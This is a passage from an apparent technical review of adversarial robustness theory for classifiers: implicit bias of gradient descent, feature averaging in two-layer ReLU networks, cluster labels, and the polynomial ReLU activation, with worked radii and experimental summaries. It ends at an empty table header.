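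Faghri and colleagues stated the general rule that, for linear classifiers, steepest descent in a given norm converges to the classifier most robust to attacks in the *dual* norm. They tested it on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than examples. As expected, coordinate descent did best against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent against $\ell_2$ attacks and sign descent against $\ell_1$ attacks, and the differences grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples. A sufficiently small explicit penalty on the corresponding norm also worked. A two-layer linear convolutional network slowly approached the maximal Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ radius.

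They then tried the Fourier attack on deep image classifiers, to which none of these guarantees apply. High-frequency perturbations of size 8/255 fooled an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, while low-frequency ones had to be as large as 50/255. Even networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks had almost no accuracy against Fourier perturbations of size 20/255, which were still visually small. Those networks had mostly been trained against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the result doesn't contradict the linear theory. But it isn't evidence that convolution alone protects a deep network as it protects a linear one.

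Part of the rule holds for homogeneous ReLU networks. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) extends the KKT theorem to steepest descent in any norm. The algorithm's norm replaces the $\ell_2$ norm in both the normalised margin and the margin problem. The theorem does not, however, prove that the direction of the weights converges. The proof follows from the fact that, under steepest flow, the speed of the weights in the algorithm's norm equals the dual norm of the gradient. This relates the fall in the loss to the growth of the weights in that norm specifically.

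In experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, each algorithm reached the largest value of its own margin. Smaller initial weights also gave larger margins, as in the diagonal example. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, behaved like sign descent just after it had fitted a pair of MNIST digits. It turned towards the $\ell_2$ margin only after the loss fell below $10^{-7}$, which an ordinary training run would probably never reach. A larger margin in the weights did not reliably mean better accuracy. When Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues switched from gradient descent to coordinate descent at the moment of perfect training accuracy, test accuracy barely improved, and it stayed well below that of networks trained with coordinate descent throughout. The path training takes before it fits the data evidently matters, and the KKT theorem does not describe it.

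*Flavors of Margin* measures margins in the weights, not resistance to attacks. The earlier paper by Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues tested attacks on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart. On clean data, gradient descent and sign descent produced nearly the same accuracy. With $\ell_\infty$ training at $\varepsilon=0.2$, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three runs. It also avoided *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack falls on new images late in training while it keeps rising on the training set.

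For a linear classifier this would be the wrong way round, since the sign-descent solution resists $\ell_1$ attacks and coordinate descent is the method suited to $\ell_\infty$. In convolutional networks with bias terms, trained on all ten digits, the order reversed again. Gradient descent did better than sign descent, and its advantage grew as attacks got larger and training data scarcer. Three runs per setting on MNIST are weak evidence for any ranking of algorithms, but the reversal is still hard to reconcile with a fixed match between optimiser and attack. Norm duality gives that match for linear classifiers because the weights multiply the input directly. With a ReLU layer in between, a small weight norm no longer implies a small dual norm of anything the attacker faces. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues point out that even for a linear classifier on fixed non-linear features, it is unclear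 which margin to compute.

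## Neurons that learn class averages, and the effect of cluster labels

For data with many nearly perpendicular clusters, Frei and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network is fragile at every KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem. This KKT result doesn't identify the function that the trained network computes. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured an explicit formula for networks that start from small weights. In the orthonormal cluster model, with $K_1$ positive and $K_2$ negative clusters, it is a positive multiple of

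$$F(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{k\le K_1}\langle\mu_k,x\rangle\Bigr)-\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{k>K_1}\langle\mu_k,x\rangle\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

This network has in effect only two neurons, one pointing along the average of the positive centres and the other along the average of the negative centres. (The sum of the centres has the same direction as their mean.) At any positive centre the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the hidden layer encodes an input's class but not its cluster. This is enough to classify clean inputs.

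*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves a similar loss of detail for orthogonally separable data, where inputs have positive inner products within a class but not across classes. On such data, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network makes the hidden features of each class point in a single direction. Perpendicular clusters are a borderline case, because the inner product between the centers of two clusters in the same class is zero rather than positive.

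### How a neuron finds the average

Write the network as $\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$. When all weights are tiny, the output is close to zero on every training example, so the exponential loss has the same slope at each of them. Gradient flow then moves neuron $j$ according to

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}\approx v_j\sum_{i:\,\langle w_j,x_i\rangle>0}y_i\,x_i .$$

The sum runs over the examples that activate the neuron. The slope of a ReLU is 1 wherever it is active, however closely the input aligns with $w_j$, so all these examples have equal weight. If $v_j>0$, positive examples pull the neuron towards themselves, while negative examples push it away until they no longer activate it. The remaining terms add up to the sum of the positive examples, which points along the class average.

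This is neuron alignment, the early phase of training in which neurons turn but stay small. In the later fitting phase they grow and keep their directions. Min and Vidal proved part of this for a simplified training set that contains only the exact centres, with small initial weights and $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$. They showed that a positive neuron already close to the class average moves closer to it during alignment. The theorem does not show that a neuron starting in a random direction gets close to the class average.

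On the simplified dataset with six positive clusters, a randomly initialized neuron is active on about three of the positive centres. The centres are perpendicular, so gradient updates from those three never change the neuron's inner product with the other three. The neuron therefore learns the average of three centres instead of the average of all six.

Noise in the data removes this obstacle. As the neuron grows along the centres that already activate it, its random inner products with the noise in a missed cluster's examples grow in magnitude, and about half of them are positive. The examples with positive inner products pull the neuron towards the missed centre, and soon the whole cluster activates it. For $\alpha=0.1$ the neuron must grow roughly tenfold before this happens, which is a small part of its total growth if the weights start near $10^{-7}$.

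Min and Vidal used that initial scale to train a network of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters, six of them positive, in 1,000 dimensions. They estimated the largest difference between $F$ and the trained network over all inputs of length 1, after rescaling the network by the best constant. The difference was small and grew slightly with the noise level $\alpha$. All neurons that contributed much to the output pointed along one of the two class averages.

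### Why the radius is $1/\sqrt K$

Start at a positive centre $\mu_k$, where $F=1$. Let the attacker move a distance $r$ against the signed sum of all centres, which as a unit vector is

$$s=\frac1{\sqrt K}\Bigl(\sum_{k\le K_1}\mu_k-\sum_{k>K_1}\mu_k\Bigr).$$

The input's inner product with every positive centre falls by $r/\sqrt K$, and its inner product with every negative centre rises by the same amount. The first neuron adds up $K_1$ of these changes and the second adds up $K_2$, so

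$$F(\mu_k-rs)=\Bigl(1-\frac{rK_1}{\sqrt K}\Bigr)-\frac{rK_2}{\sqrt K}=1-r\sqrt K .$$

The output reaches zero at $r=1/\sqrt K$. No shorter perturbation brings it to zero, because the gradient of $F$ is never longer than $\sqrt K$. The robust radius is therefore 0.316 for $K=10$ and 0.1 for $K=100$, compared with 0.707 for the best classifier. With one cluster per class ($K=2$), the two radii are equal, because the average of a single centre is the centre itself.

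With ten clusters, six of them positive, the attack changes each of the ten inner products by only 0.1. The inner product with the input's own centre drops from 1 to 0.9, and those with the five other positive centres drop from 0 to $-0.1$, so the positive centres' inner products sum to 0.4. Those with the four negative centres rise to 0.1 each, so they also sum to 0.4. A nearest-centre rule would still classify the input correctly, because it would compare 0.9 with 0.1.

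The attack direction depends only on an input's class, so the attacker doesn't need to know which cluster the input came from. One perturbation works for all positive inputs, and its opposite works for all negative ones.

Noise hardly blurs this threshold. Min and Vidal proved that an attack of length $(1+\rho)/\sqrt K$ along this direction fails with probability at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{Cd\rho^2}{K\alpha^2}\right)$$

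for some constant $C$, and that $F$ withstands attacks slightly shorter than $1/\sqrt K$. For $d=1000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=10$, noise typically shifts the attacked output by about 0.01, so an attack 5% longer than $1/\sqrt K$ already succeeds almost every time.

### A theorem for finite training

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for ordinary gradient descent with the logistic loss. Its clusters are noisier than those above because it sets $\alpha=1$, which makes the noise about as long as the cluster centres.

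The theorem holds between about $1/\eta$ and $\exp(\sqrt K)$ training steps, where $\eta$ is the step size and the upper limit omits logarithmic factors. With high probability, every positive neuron then has weights close to $\lambda\sum_{k\le K_1}\mu_k$ and every negative neuron has weights close to $\lambda\sum_{k>K_1}\mu_k$, with the same $\lambda$ and negligible biases. The network classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly and almost none under attacks of order $1/\sqrt K$. Unlike the KKT result, this one applies at a stage that a training run could reach.

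The proof tracks how much of each centre and each noise vector a neuron's weights contain. An example from cluster $k$ is $\mu_k$ plus its own noise, so a gradient step on it adds the same multiple of each to the weights. All examples in the cluster share the centre, but their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the centre comes to dominate the weights.

After the first step, every positive example activates every positive neuron, and every negative example activates every negative neuron. From then on, how fast a centre's coefficient grows depends only on the slope of the loss at that cluster's examples. For a correctly classified example with an output of size $q$, the slope has size $1/(1+e^q)$, so examples with smaller outputs get larger updates and catch up. Li and colleagues show that the gap between any two training outputs stays below a bound that vanishes as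 $K$ grows. The coefficients of all clusters in a class therefore grow together, roughly like $\log(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps. Clusters of the opposite class can only push a neuron away from their centres, and the ReLU switches off on their examples before their coefficients become large.

The assumptions are restrictive. The second-layer weights are fixed at $1/m$ for half of the $2m$ neurons and $-1/m$ for the rest, whereas the original conjecture lets both layers train. The centres must be exactly perpendicular and equally long, the two classes must have comparable numbers of clusters, and the initial weights must be tiny. The step size can be at most of order $1/d^2$, the number of examples must be at least of order $K^7$, and the dimension must be at least of order $K^{10}$. If the hidden constants were 1, ten clusters would require ten million examples in ten billion dimensions. Li and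 colleagues say they chose these powers for ease of calculation and that smaller ones may suffice.

The attack in their proof is also longer than necessary. Its length is $2(1+c)/\sqrt K$, where $c\ge1$ bounds the ratio between the numbers of clusters in the two classes. Even with equal numbers of clusters, the length is $4/\sqrt K$, which is below the universal limit of 0.707 only when $K$ is larger than 32. The formula for the weights gives a shorter length of $1/\sqrt K$.

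### Naming the cluster instead of the class

Li and colleagues then kept the inputs and changed what the network had to predict. Each training example now carries the label of its cluster, one of $K$, and the network has an output $f_j$ for every cluster. Each output is the average of a few ReLU neurons of its own. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities,

$$p_j(x)=\frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}},$$

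and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_j$ for an example from cluster $j$. To get back a binary answer, they add up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones.

Cluster labels change how training moves each neuron. The derivative of the loss with respect to $f_j$ is $p_j-1$ for an example from cluster $j$ and $p_j$ for any other example. All probabilities start near $1/K$, so with ten clusters, a neuron belonging to output $j$ is initially pulled towards $\mu_j$ with a weight of about 0.9 and pushed, with a weight of about 0.1, away from every other centre that activates it. This includes the centres of other clusters in the same class, which pulled the neuron as strongly as $\mu_j$ did under class labels.

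Under the same assumptions on data and initial weights, Li and colleagues proved that after at least order $K^8/\eta$ training steps, every neuron of output $j$ is close to $\lambda\mu_j$, with $\lambda$ at least of order $\log K$. The binary classifier built from this network has a robust radius of constant order, so the radius no longer shrinks as the number of clusters grows. Their proof gives a radius of 0.1, the same as that of the class-average classifier at $K=100$.

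The learned weights imply a better radius than that. An attack of length $r$ leaves the correct output ahead of each rival by at least $\lambda(1-\sqrt2\,r)$, and the $K_2$ negative outputs together can make up a deficit of at most $\ln K_2$. So, apart from noise, a positive input stays correctly classified as long as

$$r<\frac1{\sqrt2}\Bigl(1-\frac{\ln K_2}{\lambda}\Bigr).$$

With five negative clusters and $\lambda=10$, this is 0.59, and it approaches 0.707 as $\lambda$ grows. The formula also shows why $\lambda$ must be at least of order $\log K$ for the network to be robust.

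Cluster labels do not make this outcome inevitable, even though the network can no longer ignore which cluster an input belongs to. In a counterexample by Li and colleagues, output $j$ has a single neuron whose weights are $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all centres in its class. At the centre of cluster $j$, this output is 2, the other outputs of the same class are 1, and those of the opposite class are 0. The network identifies the clusters correctly, and at the scale used in their proof its loss is exponentially small.

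But it still contains the class average. Under the attack along $-s$, the correct output of a positive input falls to $2-(K_1+1)r/\sqrt K$ while every negative output rises to $(K_2+1)r/\sqrt K$. They meet at

$$r=\frac{2\sqrt K}{K+2},$$

which is 0.53 for ten clusters and 0.20 for a hundred. Both this network and the robust one fit the cluster labels, and it is gradient descent from small weights that picks the robust one. The same kind of training picked the fragile network when the labels were binary.

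The way cluster outputs are converted to a binary answer also matters. Suppose each output is exactly $\sigma(\langle\mu_j,x\rangle)$, and the classifier adds the outputs of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones, without a softmax. An attacker can lower the correct output slightly and raise all $K_2$ negative outputs by the same small amount, and these changes add up as they did in the class-average network. The radius is then only $1/\sqrt{K_2+1}$, or 0.41 for five negative clusters and 0.14 for fifty. For robustness, neurons that point to individual centres must be combined with something that suppresses the many small responses. A softmax does this, and so does a negative bias that keeps each neuron at zero when its inner product with the input is small, as in the network that Frei and colleagues built by hand.

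### Synthetic clusters and handwritten digits

In their synthetic experiment, Li and colleagues used ten clusters, five in each class, in 3,072 dimensions. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, with a step size of 0.001 and initial weights of about $10^{-5}$. The theorem requires a step size of order $10^{-7}$ in this dimension, so the experiment is far outside its conditions.

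The weights still matched the prediction. A neuron that points exactly along the average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.447$ with each of them. With binary labels, Li and colleagues found that each neuron had nearly equal cosines, between 0.4 and 0.5, with the five centres of its class, and much smaller ones with the other five. With cluster labels, each output's weights had a large cosine with one centre, above 0.8 at the highest, and small cosines with the rest.

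They also varied the settings one at a time. Increasing the training set to 50,000 examples did not reduce the averaging. It persisted when the centres were between half and twice their original length relative to the noise, when their lengths differed by a factor of more than two, and when they had small correlations of up to 0.009. It did depend on a small step size and small initial weights. A network with larger initial weights can have neurons that don't point to the class averages, but this doesn't make it robust, because the KKT result still applies once the loss is small.

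Li and colleagues attacked both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), and the one trained with cluster labels kept a higher accuracy as the attacks grew. PGD searches for a harmful perturbation by repeated gradient steps and can miss one that exists. They combined the ten outputs by adding and subtracting raw values instead of using the theorem's softmax rule. With this conversion, and with weights exactly along the centres, the expected radii are 0.41 for cluster labels and 0.32 for binary labels. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's claim that cluster labels improve robustness, but probably understates how much they can help.

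Adversarial training without cluster labels also made the network more robust. Li and colleagues widened the network tenfold for this test and got the best robustness by training against attacks of length 40. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$, so the attacks were 0.72 times as long as the centres, slightly more than the 0.707 that is the most any classifier can withstand on this data. The neurons partly separated the clusters, though less cleanly than with cluster labels, and the network was slightly less robust than with them. The binary labels therefore contain enough information to find a more robust network if the loss penalises fragile ones.

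On MNIST the natural clusters are the ten digits, and the binary task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a deep convolutional network with skip connections, once with the labels "even" and "odd" and once with all ten digit labels. The network trained with digit labels was more accurate under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of increasing size. They report that training with all ten labels also gave higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where the binary task merged the ten classes into two.

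This agrees with the theory but does not test its mechanism. Digit labels give the network more information about each image, which could improve robustness in other ways, and comparing accuracies doesn't show whether the layers of a ResNet average anything. There is at least some reason to expect clusters in MNIST, because Min and Vidal found that after subtracting the mean image, two images of the same digit tend to have a large positive correlation, while images of different digits tend to have a small or negative one.

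### When the targets are correlated

The theorem on cluster labels assumes perpendicular centres. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu, 2024) uses a regression problem to show how correlation between directions can make it harder for neurons to learn them individually. The inputs are standard Gaussian noise, with no clusters. The target function is a sum $\sum_{j=1}^k\sigma^*(\langle v_j,x\rangle)$ over $k$ unit vectors $v_j$, and the paper studies whether neurons learn these vectors or their average.

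The training also differs from classification. Every neuron $w$ keeps length 1, and the loss rewards correlation between the network's output and the target. With this loss the neurons don't interact, so one can follow each of them separately. The activation has no linear or quadratic part, in the sense of its expansion in Hermite polynomials (a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs). If the expansion contains only the polynomial of degree $p\ge3$, the loss is a constant minus a multiple of $\sum_j\langle v_j,w\rangle^p$, and the pull on the neuron is proportional to

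$$\sum_{j=1}^k\langle v_j,w\rangle^{p-1}\,v_j ,$$

of which only the part perpendicular to $w$ turns the neuron.

Here closer targets pull the neuron harder. For perpendicular targets, Şimşek and colleagues proved that a neuron with positive inner products with all of them converges to the nearest one. The average of the targets is a saddle point, where the pulls balance but a slight tilt towards one target grows. Since each neuron converges to its nearest target independently of the other neurons, slightly more than $k\ln k$ neurons are enough to reach all $k$ targets with high probability.

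Now suppose that every pair of targets has the same inner product $\beta\ge0$. The average stays a saddle as long as $\beta$ is below

$$\beta_c=\frac{p-2}{k+p-2}$$

and becomes a local minimum of the loss above it. For $p=3$ the threshold is $1/(k+1)$, which is about 0.09 for ten targets and 0.01 for a hundred. The more targets there are, the less correlation it takes to make the average stable.

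The case of two targets and $p=3$ is simple enough to check by hand. Let the targets lie at angles $\varphi$ and $-\varphi$ from their average, and tilt the neuron by $\theta$ within their plane. The correlation with the target function is then proportional to

$$\cos^3(\varphi-\theta)+\cos^3(\varphi+\theta).$$

Its second derivative at $\theta=0$ has the sign of $2\sin^2\varphi-\cos^2\varphi$. The average is a saddle if this is positive, because tilting towards either target then increases the correlation, and it is stable if this is negative. The sign changes at $\tan^2\varphi=\tfrac12$, where the inner product of the two targets is $\cos2\varphi=\tfrac13$, as the formula predicts. The average therefore becomes stable while the targets are still about 70 degrees apart.

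A local minimum is guaranteed to attract only neurons that start near it. In simulations with two targets, Şimşek and colleagues found that neurons from random starts also switched from converging to the nearest target to converging to the average, at a correlation close to but not exactly $\beta_c$.

The threshold's numerical value doesn't carry over to ReLU classifiers, because a ReLU has a linear part, and Şimşek and colleagues note that their convergence argument fails for activations with one. But the formula for the pull shows that a linear part ($p=1$) makes near and distant targets pull equally hard, because the factor $\langle v_j,w\rangle^{p-1}$ equals 1. Similarly, all the clusters that activate a ReLU neuron pull on it equally, and with binary labels the neuron moves to the class average even when the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular.

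## Replacing ReLU with a polynomial activation

Cluster labels keep neurons from drifting towards the class average, but somebody has to know the clusters. In 2024 Min and Vidal proposed a remedy that leaves the data and the binary labels alone and changes only the activation. With their *polynomial ReLU*, or pReLU (unrelated to the "parametric ReLU" of the same abbreviation), a two-layer network computes

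$$f_p(x;\theta)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

For $p=1$ this is the ordinary ReLU network. For an input of length 1, each neuron's activation equals

$$\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\cos^{p-1}(w_j,x),$$

which is the ReLU output times a factor that falls as the angle between input and neuron widens. With $p=3$, an input at 60 degrees from the neuron gets a quarter of the response that a ReLU would give. Dividing by the weight norm keeps the network homogeneous of degree 2 for every $p$, just like a two-layer ReLU network.

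### Where a neuron ends up

Take the simplified training set that contains only the exact centres, and let all weights be tiny. Write $u$ for the direction of a positive neuron (one with $v_j>0$) and $c_k=\langle\mu_k,u\rangle$ for its cosine with centre $k$. Min and Vidal showed that during the alignment phase the neuron turns according to

$$\frac{du}{dt}\approx P_u^\perp\sum_{k:\,c_k>0}y_k\;p\,c_k^{\,p-1}\,\mu_k ,$$

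where $P_u^\perp$ removes the component along $u$ and $y_k$ is the class label of cluster $k$. With $p=1$ all the active centres have the same weight, as before. With $p=3$ the weight is $3c_k^2$, so a centre with twice the cosine pulls four times as hard.

To see where this leads, compare two positive clusters $k$ and $l$ that both activate the neuron. Taking the inner product of the equation with each centre gives the growth rates of $c_k$ and $c_l$, and their difference is

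$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{c_k}{c_l}=p\,\bigl(c_k^{\,p-2}-c_l^{\,p-2}\bigr).$$

Suppose the neuron starts closer to $\mu_k$, so that $c_k>c_l$. With $p=1$ the right-hand side is $1/c_k-1/c_l$, which is negative, so the lead of cluster $k$ shrinks until the cosines are equal and the neuron points at an average of the centres. With $p=2$ the right-hand side is zero, so the neuron keeps whatever mixture of centres it started with. The lead grows only for $p>2$, in which case the neuron ends at the single centre that was nearest at the start. Negative centres push the neuron away for every $p$.

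In 2024 Min and Vidal proved a more local version of this. During alignment, a positive ReLU neuron inside a small neighbourhood of the class average stays there. With pReLU and $p\ge3$, a positive neuron that starts outside that neighbourhood cannot enter it, and neurons inside the neighbourhood of an individual centre stay there.

A larger exponent makes the choice of centre sharper but also slower. If one cluster dominates the pull, its cosine obeys $dc/dt=p\,c^{p-1}(1-c^2)$, and the time to grow from a small value $c_0$ to order 1 is about

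$$\frac{1}{p\,(p-2)\,c_0^{\,p-2}} .$$

A random neuron in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.03 with any given centre, so the time is about 11 units for $p=3$, 125 for $p=4$ and 42,000 for $p=6$. Min and Vidal note that as $p$ grows, the activation tends to zero on every input that isn't exactly aligned with the neuron, so the gradient also vanishes and training stalls. They therefore conjectured that training finds the individual centres only for $p$ between 3 and some upper limit, which they did not determine.

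### The same threshold in the margin problem

This argument holds only for small initial weights. The parameter-space margin problem doesn't involve the initial weights, yet it has the same threshold at $p=2$.

Let a neuron have direction $u$ and strength $a=|v|\,\|w\|$. Its output at centre $k$ has size $a\,c_k^{\,p}$, where $c_k$ is the cosine between $u$ and that centre, and the smallest weights with that strength add $a$ to the objective $\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2$. A single neuron along the average of $K_1$ positive centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K_1}$ with each, so it needs strength $K_1^{p/2}$ to output 1 at all of them. Using one neuron per centre needs a total strength of $K_1$. With 12 positive clusters, the single neuron needs strength 3.5 with ReLU ($p=1$) and 41.6 with $p=3$, while one neuron per centre needs a total of 12 in both cases. The two options need the same total strength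 at $p=2$.

For $p>2$, the individual centres are the best neuron directions on this training set. The squared cosines of $u$ with perpendicular centres sum to at most 1, so $\sum_k c_k^{\,p}\le1$, with equality only if $u$ is one of the centres. A neuron of strength $a$ can therefore contribute at most $a$ to the summed outputs, and $K_1$ outputs of 1 require a total strength of at least $K_1$. Gradient training may still stop at a worse KKT point, but a small weight norm and a large robust radius no longer conflict the way they do for ReLU.

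### Suppressing the small responses

Suppose training has found the centres, so that the network computes

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{k\le K_1}\sigma(\langle\mu_k,x\rangle)^p-\sum_{k>K_1}\sigma(\langle\mu_k,x\rangle)^p .$$

With $p=1$ this is the fragile combination from the discussion of cluster labels. Consider an attack on a positive centre that lowers the input's inner product with its own centre by $q$ and raises its inner products with $m$ negative centres by $b$ each. The output reaches zero when $(1-q)^p=m\,b^p$, and the shortest such attack has length

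$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m^{2/p-1}}} .$$

For $p=1$ this is $1/\sqrt{1+m}$, so the attacker does best by using all $K_2$ negative clusters. With four negative clusters, the radius is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.447$. The perturbation changes each of the five inner products by 0.2, so the correct neuron's response of 0.8 equals the sum of the other four responses, which are 0.2 each. If the responses are cubed, the same perturbation leaves 0.512 for the correct class and a total of 0.032 for the other.

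At $p=2$, the attack needs length $\sqrt2/2$ however many clusters it uses. For $p>2$, spreading the attack over several clusters makes it longer. For example, with $p=3$ and four negative clusters, it needs length 0.78. Uneven attacks do no better, because for $p\ge2$ the $\ell_p$ norm of the raised inner products is at most their $\ell_2$ norm. The attacker can therefore do no better than move towards a single rival centre, so the radius is $\sqrt2/2\approx0.707$, the largest that any classifier can achieve on this data.

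A polynomial activation does not help if the neurons still point at class averages. If both classes have the same number of clusters and each class has one neuron of equal strength, the decision boundary is where the two neurons' inner products with the input are equal. Raising both inner products to the same power doesn't move that boundary. The radii for four positive and four negative clusters are as follows.

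| Neurons point to | $p=1$ | $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| the two class averages | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| the eight centres | 0.447 | 0.707 |

Finding the centres without the power gains about a quarter, and the power without the centres gains nothing. Together they double the radius.

Noise does not change this much if the dimension is high enough. Min and Vidal proved that, for $p\ge2$, $F^{(p)}$ withstands every attack of length $(\sqrt2-\delta)/2$ with probability at least

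$$1-2(K+1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,d\,\delta^2}{2K^2\alpha^2}\right).$$

For $d=1000$, $\alpha=0.1$, $K=10$, $\delta=0.2$ and the usual Gaussian constant $C=\tfrac12$, the radius is 0.607 and the failure probability is about 0.1%. The $K^2$ in the exponent makes this guarantee weaker than the one for the Bayes classifier, probably because the proof adds up the noise from all opposing clusters as if it always pointed the wrong way.

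### From a conjecture to a theorem

Min and Vidal (2024) do not prove that training reaches $F^{(p)}$, but their experiments support the idea. They trained the same network with $p=3$ on the ten-cluster data that had produced class averages with ReLU. Every neuron that contributed much to the output now pointed at an individual centre, and each of the ten centres had at least one such neuron. The trained network was close to a multiple of $F^{(3)}$ and withstood much larger $\ell_2$ attacks than the ReLU network. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became even more fragile, as a radius of $1/\sqrt K$ implies, while the pReLU network stayed robust.

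In 2025 Min and Vidal proved convergence for every $p>2$. Up to logarithmic factors, their theorem has these conditions:

- The loss is the square loss, $\tfrac12(y-f_p(x))^2$.
- The noise level $\alpha$ is at most some small $\alpha_0$, and the dimension is at least of order $\alpha_0^{-2}$.
- The training set has equally many examples from each cluster, at least of order $\alpha_0^{-2}$ and far fewer than $\exp(\alpha_0^{-2})$.
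- The weights start tiny and *balanced*, meaning that $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$ for each neuron.
- Each neuron starts clearly nearer in angle to one centre of its own class than to the others, or else clearly away from all of them, and every centre has at least one neuron that starts nearest to it.

Then, with high probability, gradient flow brings the network within order $\alpha_0^2$ of $F^{(p)}$ everywhere on the unit sphere after a time of order $\ln(1/\alpha_0)$. The network stays that close for a further period, which is longer when the noise is smaller. The resulting classifier withstands attacks of length up to $\sqrt2/2$ minus a term of order $\alpha_0^{2/p}$, even though training uses no adversarial examples.

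The proof follows the two phases. In the first, while the weights are small, each neuron's cosine with its nearest centre rises to within order $\alpha_0^2$ of 1. In the second, the neurons grow. Let $z$ be the sum of $\|w_j\|^2$ over the neurons at one centre, which equals the size of the network's output there. Apart from noise, $dz/dt$ is proportional to $z(1-z)$, so every centre's output settles at 1. Neurons that start away from all the centres of their class stay too small to affect the output significantly.

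Some of the conditions look like conveniences, such as the upper limit on the number of examples, which excludes outliers so far from their centre that they fail to activate the neuron. Others are further from practice, such as the theorem's initial scale of order $\alpha_0^{8K}$. For $\alpha_0=0.1$ and ten clusters, this would be $10^{-80}$ if the hidden constant were 1, but the experiments work with $10^{-7}$ and even $10^{-2}$.

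The theorem probably also understates the robustness of a network that comes close to $F^{(3)}$. Min and Vidal show that an error of $\nu$ in the output reduces the radius by at most $4\nu^{1/p}$. For $p=3$ and $\nu=0.01$ this bound is 0.86, more than the whole radius. But at an exact centre, the attack towards a single rival leaves an output of $(1-r/\sqrt2)^3-(r/\sqrt2)^3$, which falls to 0.01 only when $r$ is within about 0.01 of the limit.

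An ordinary random start violates the last condition. In high dimension, a random neuron is almost perpendicular to every centre. Its cosines with the centres are of order $1/\sqrt d$, and so are the differences between them, but the theorem needs a difference that doesn't shrink with $d$. When the differences are this small, the particular examples in the training set can determine which centre the neuron aligns with. Min and Vidal call the period before neurons settle on a centre a burn-in phase. They have no proof for it because they can't track which examples activate which neurons during that period.

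To test this, they trained two networks on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. One started from a plain random initialization, and the other from a random initialization in which they had moved each neuron 5% of the way towards a randomly chosen centre. Both networks converged to $F^{(3)}$, and the only difference was that the first took longer to align.

The square loss matters only in the second phase. When the output is zero, the square, exponential and logistic losses have the same slope up to a constant factor, so the neurons turn the same way under all three. But with the exponential loss, the output at a centre follows $dz/dt\propto z\,e^{-z}$ and never converges. Min and Vidal leave that case open.

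### Twenty clusters and the networks that fail

To see how much robustness depends on the activation, Min and Vidal trained several classifiers on the same data, with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The two-layer networks had 200 neurons, no biases and small initial weights. The pReLU network with $p=3$ was nearly as robust as the Bayes classifier. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a two-layer tanh network and logistic regression all failed under much smaller attacks.

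Logistic regression could not have been robust here, because the most robust linear classifier without a bias has a radius of only $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.224$ on these centres, and adding a bias barely increases it. The class averages that the ReLU network learns have the same radius. Tanh also fails, so a curved activation isn't enough. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so with small initial weights the examples again influence training about equally. Extra depth did not make up for the activation in the four-layer network.

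Min and Vidal also tried the polynomial activation $\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)^3$ without dividing by $\|w\|^2$. Training this network also failed to give a robust classifier, even though the two networks can compute the same functions if $v_j$ is rescaled. As with the linear networks, the parameterisation alone changed the result of training.

The margin problem suggests a reason. Without the division, the network is homogeneous of degree $p+1$ instead of 2, and a neuron's squared weight norm grows only like its strength to the power $2/(p+1)$. One neuron along the class average then needs a relative squared norm of $K_1^{p/(p+1)}$, compared with $K_1$ for separate neurons. For $p=3$ and 12 clusters, that is 6.4 against 12. The average needs the smaller norm at every exponent, because the norm grows more slowly than the strength. This is an explanation after the fact and not a proof, since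 the plain polynomial still gives nearby centres a stronger pull. But it fits the result and shows why pReLU includes the denominator.

pReLU itself also failed when the initial weights were large, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01.

### Even and odd digits

Min and Vidal also tested pReLU on telling even MNIST digits from odd ones. They subtracted the mean image and scaled every image to the same length. The scaling matters because pReLU's output grows with the $p$-th power of the input's length and would otherwise explode or vanish at large $p$.

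Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 neurons for 50 epochs, using the Adam optimiser and initial weights of ordinary size. Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose with $p$, and accuracy on clean images was slightly better for $p>1$ than for ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism from the cluster model can't fully explain the robustness. The *stable rank* of the hidden features, a measure of how many independent directions they effectively occupy, was much larger for pReLU, which means the features of a class collapsed less. Min and Vidal conjecture that this is the source of the robustness.

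Min and Vidal also found a gain on the ordinary ten-digit task, which is harder to explain. Each class in that task is a single digit, so the network has no hidden clusters to miss and the theory predicts no particular gain. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Attack | ReLU | $p=2$ | $p=3$ | $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
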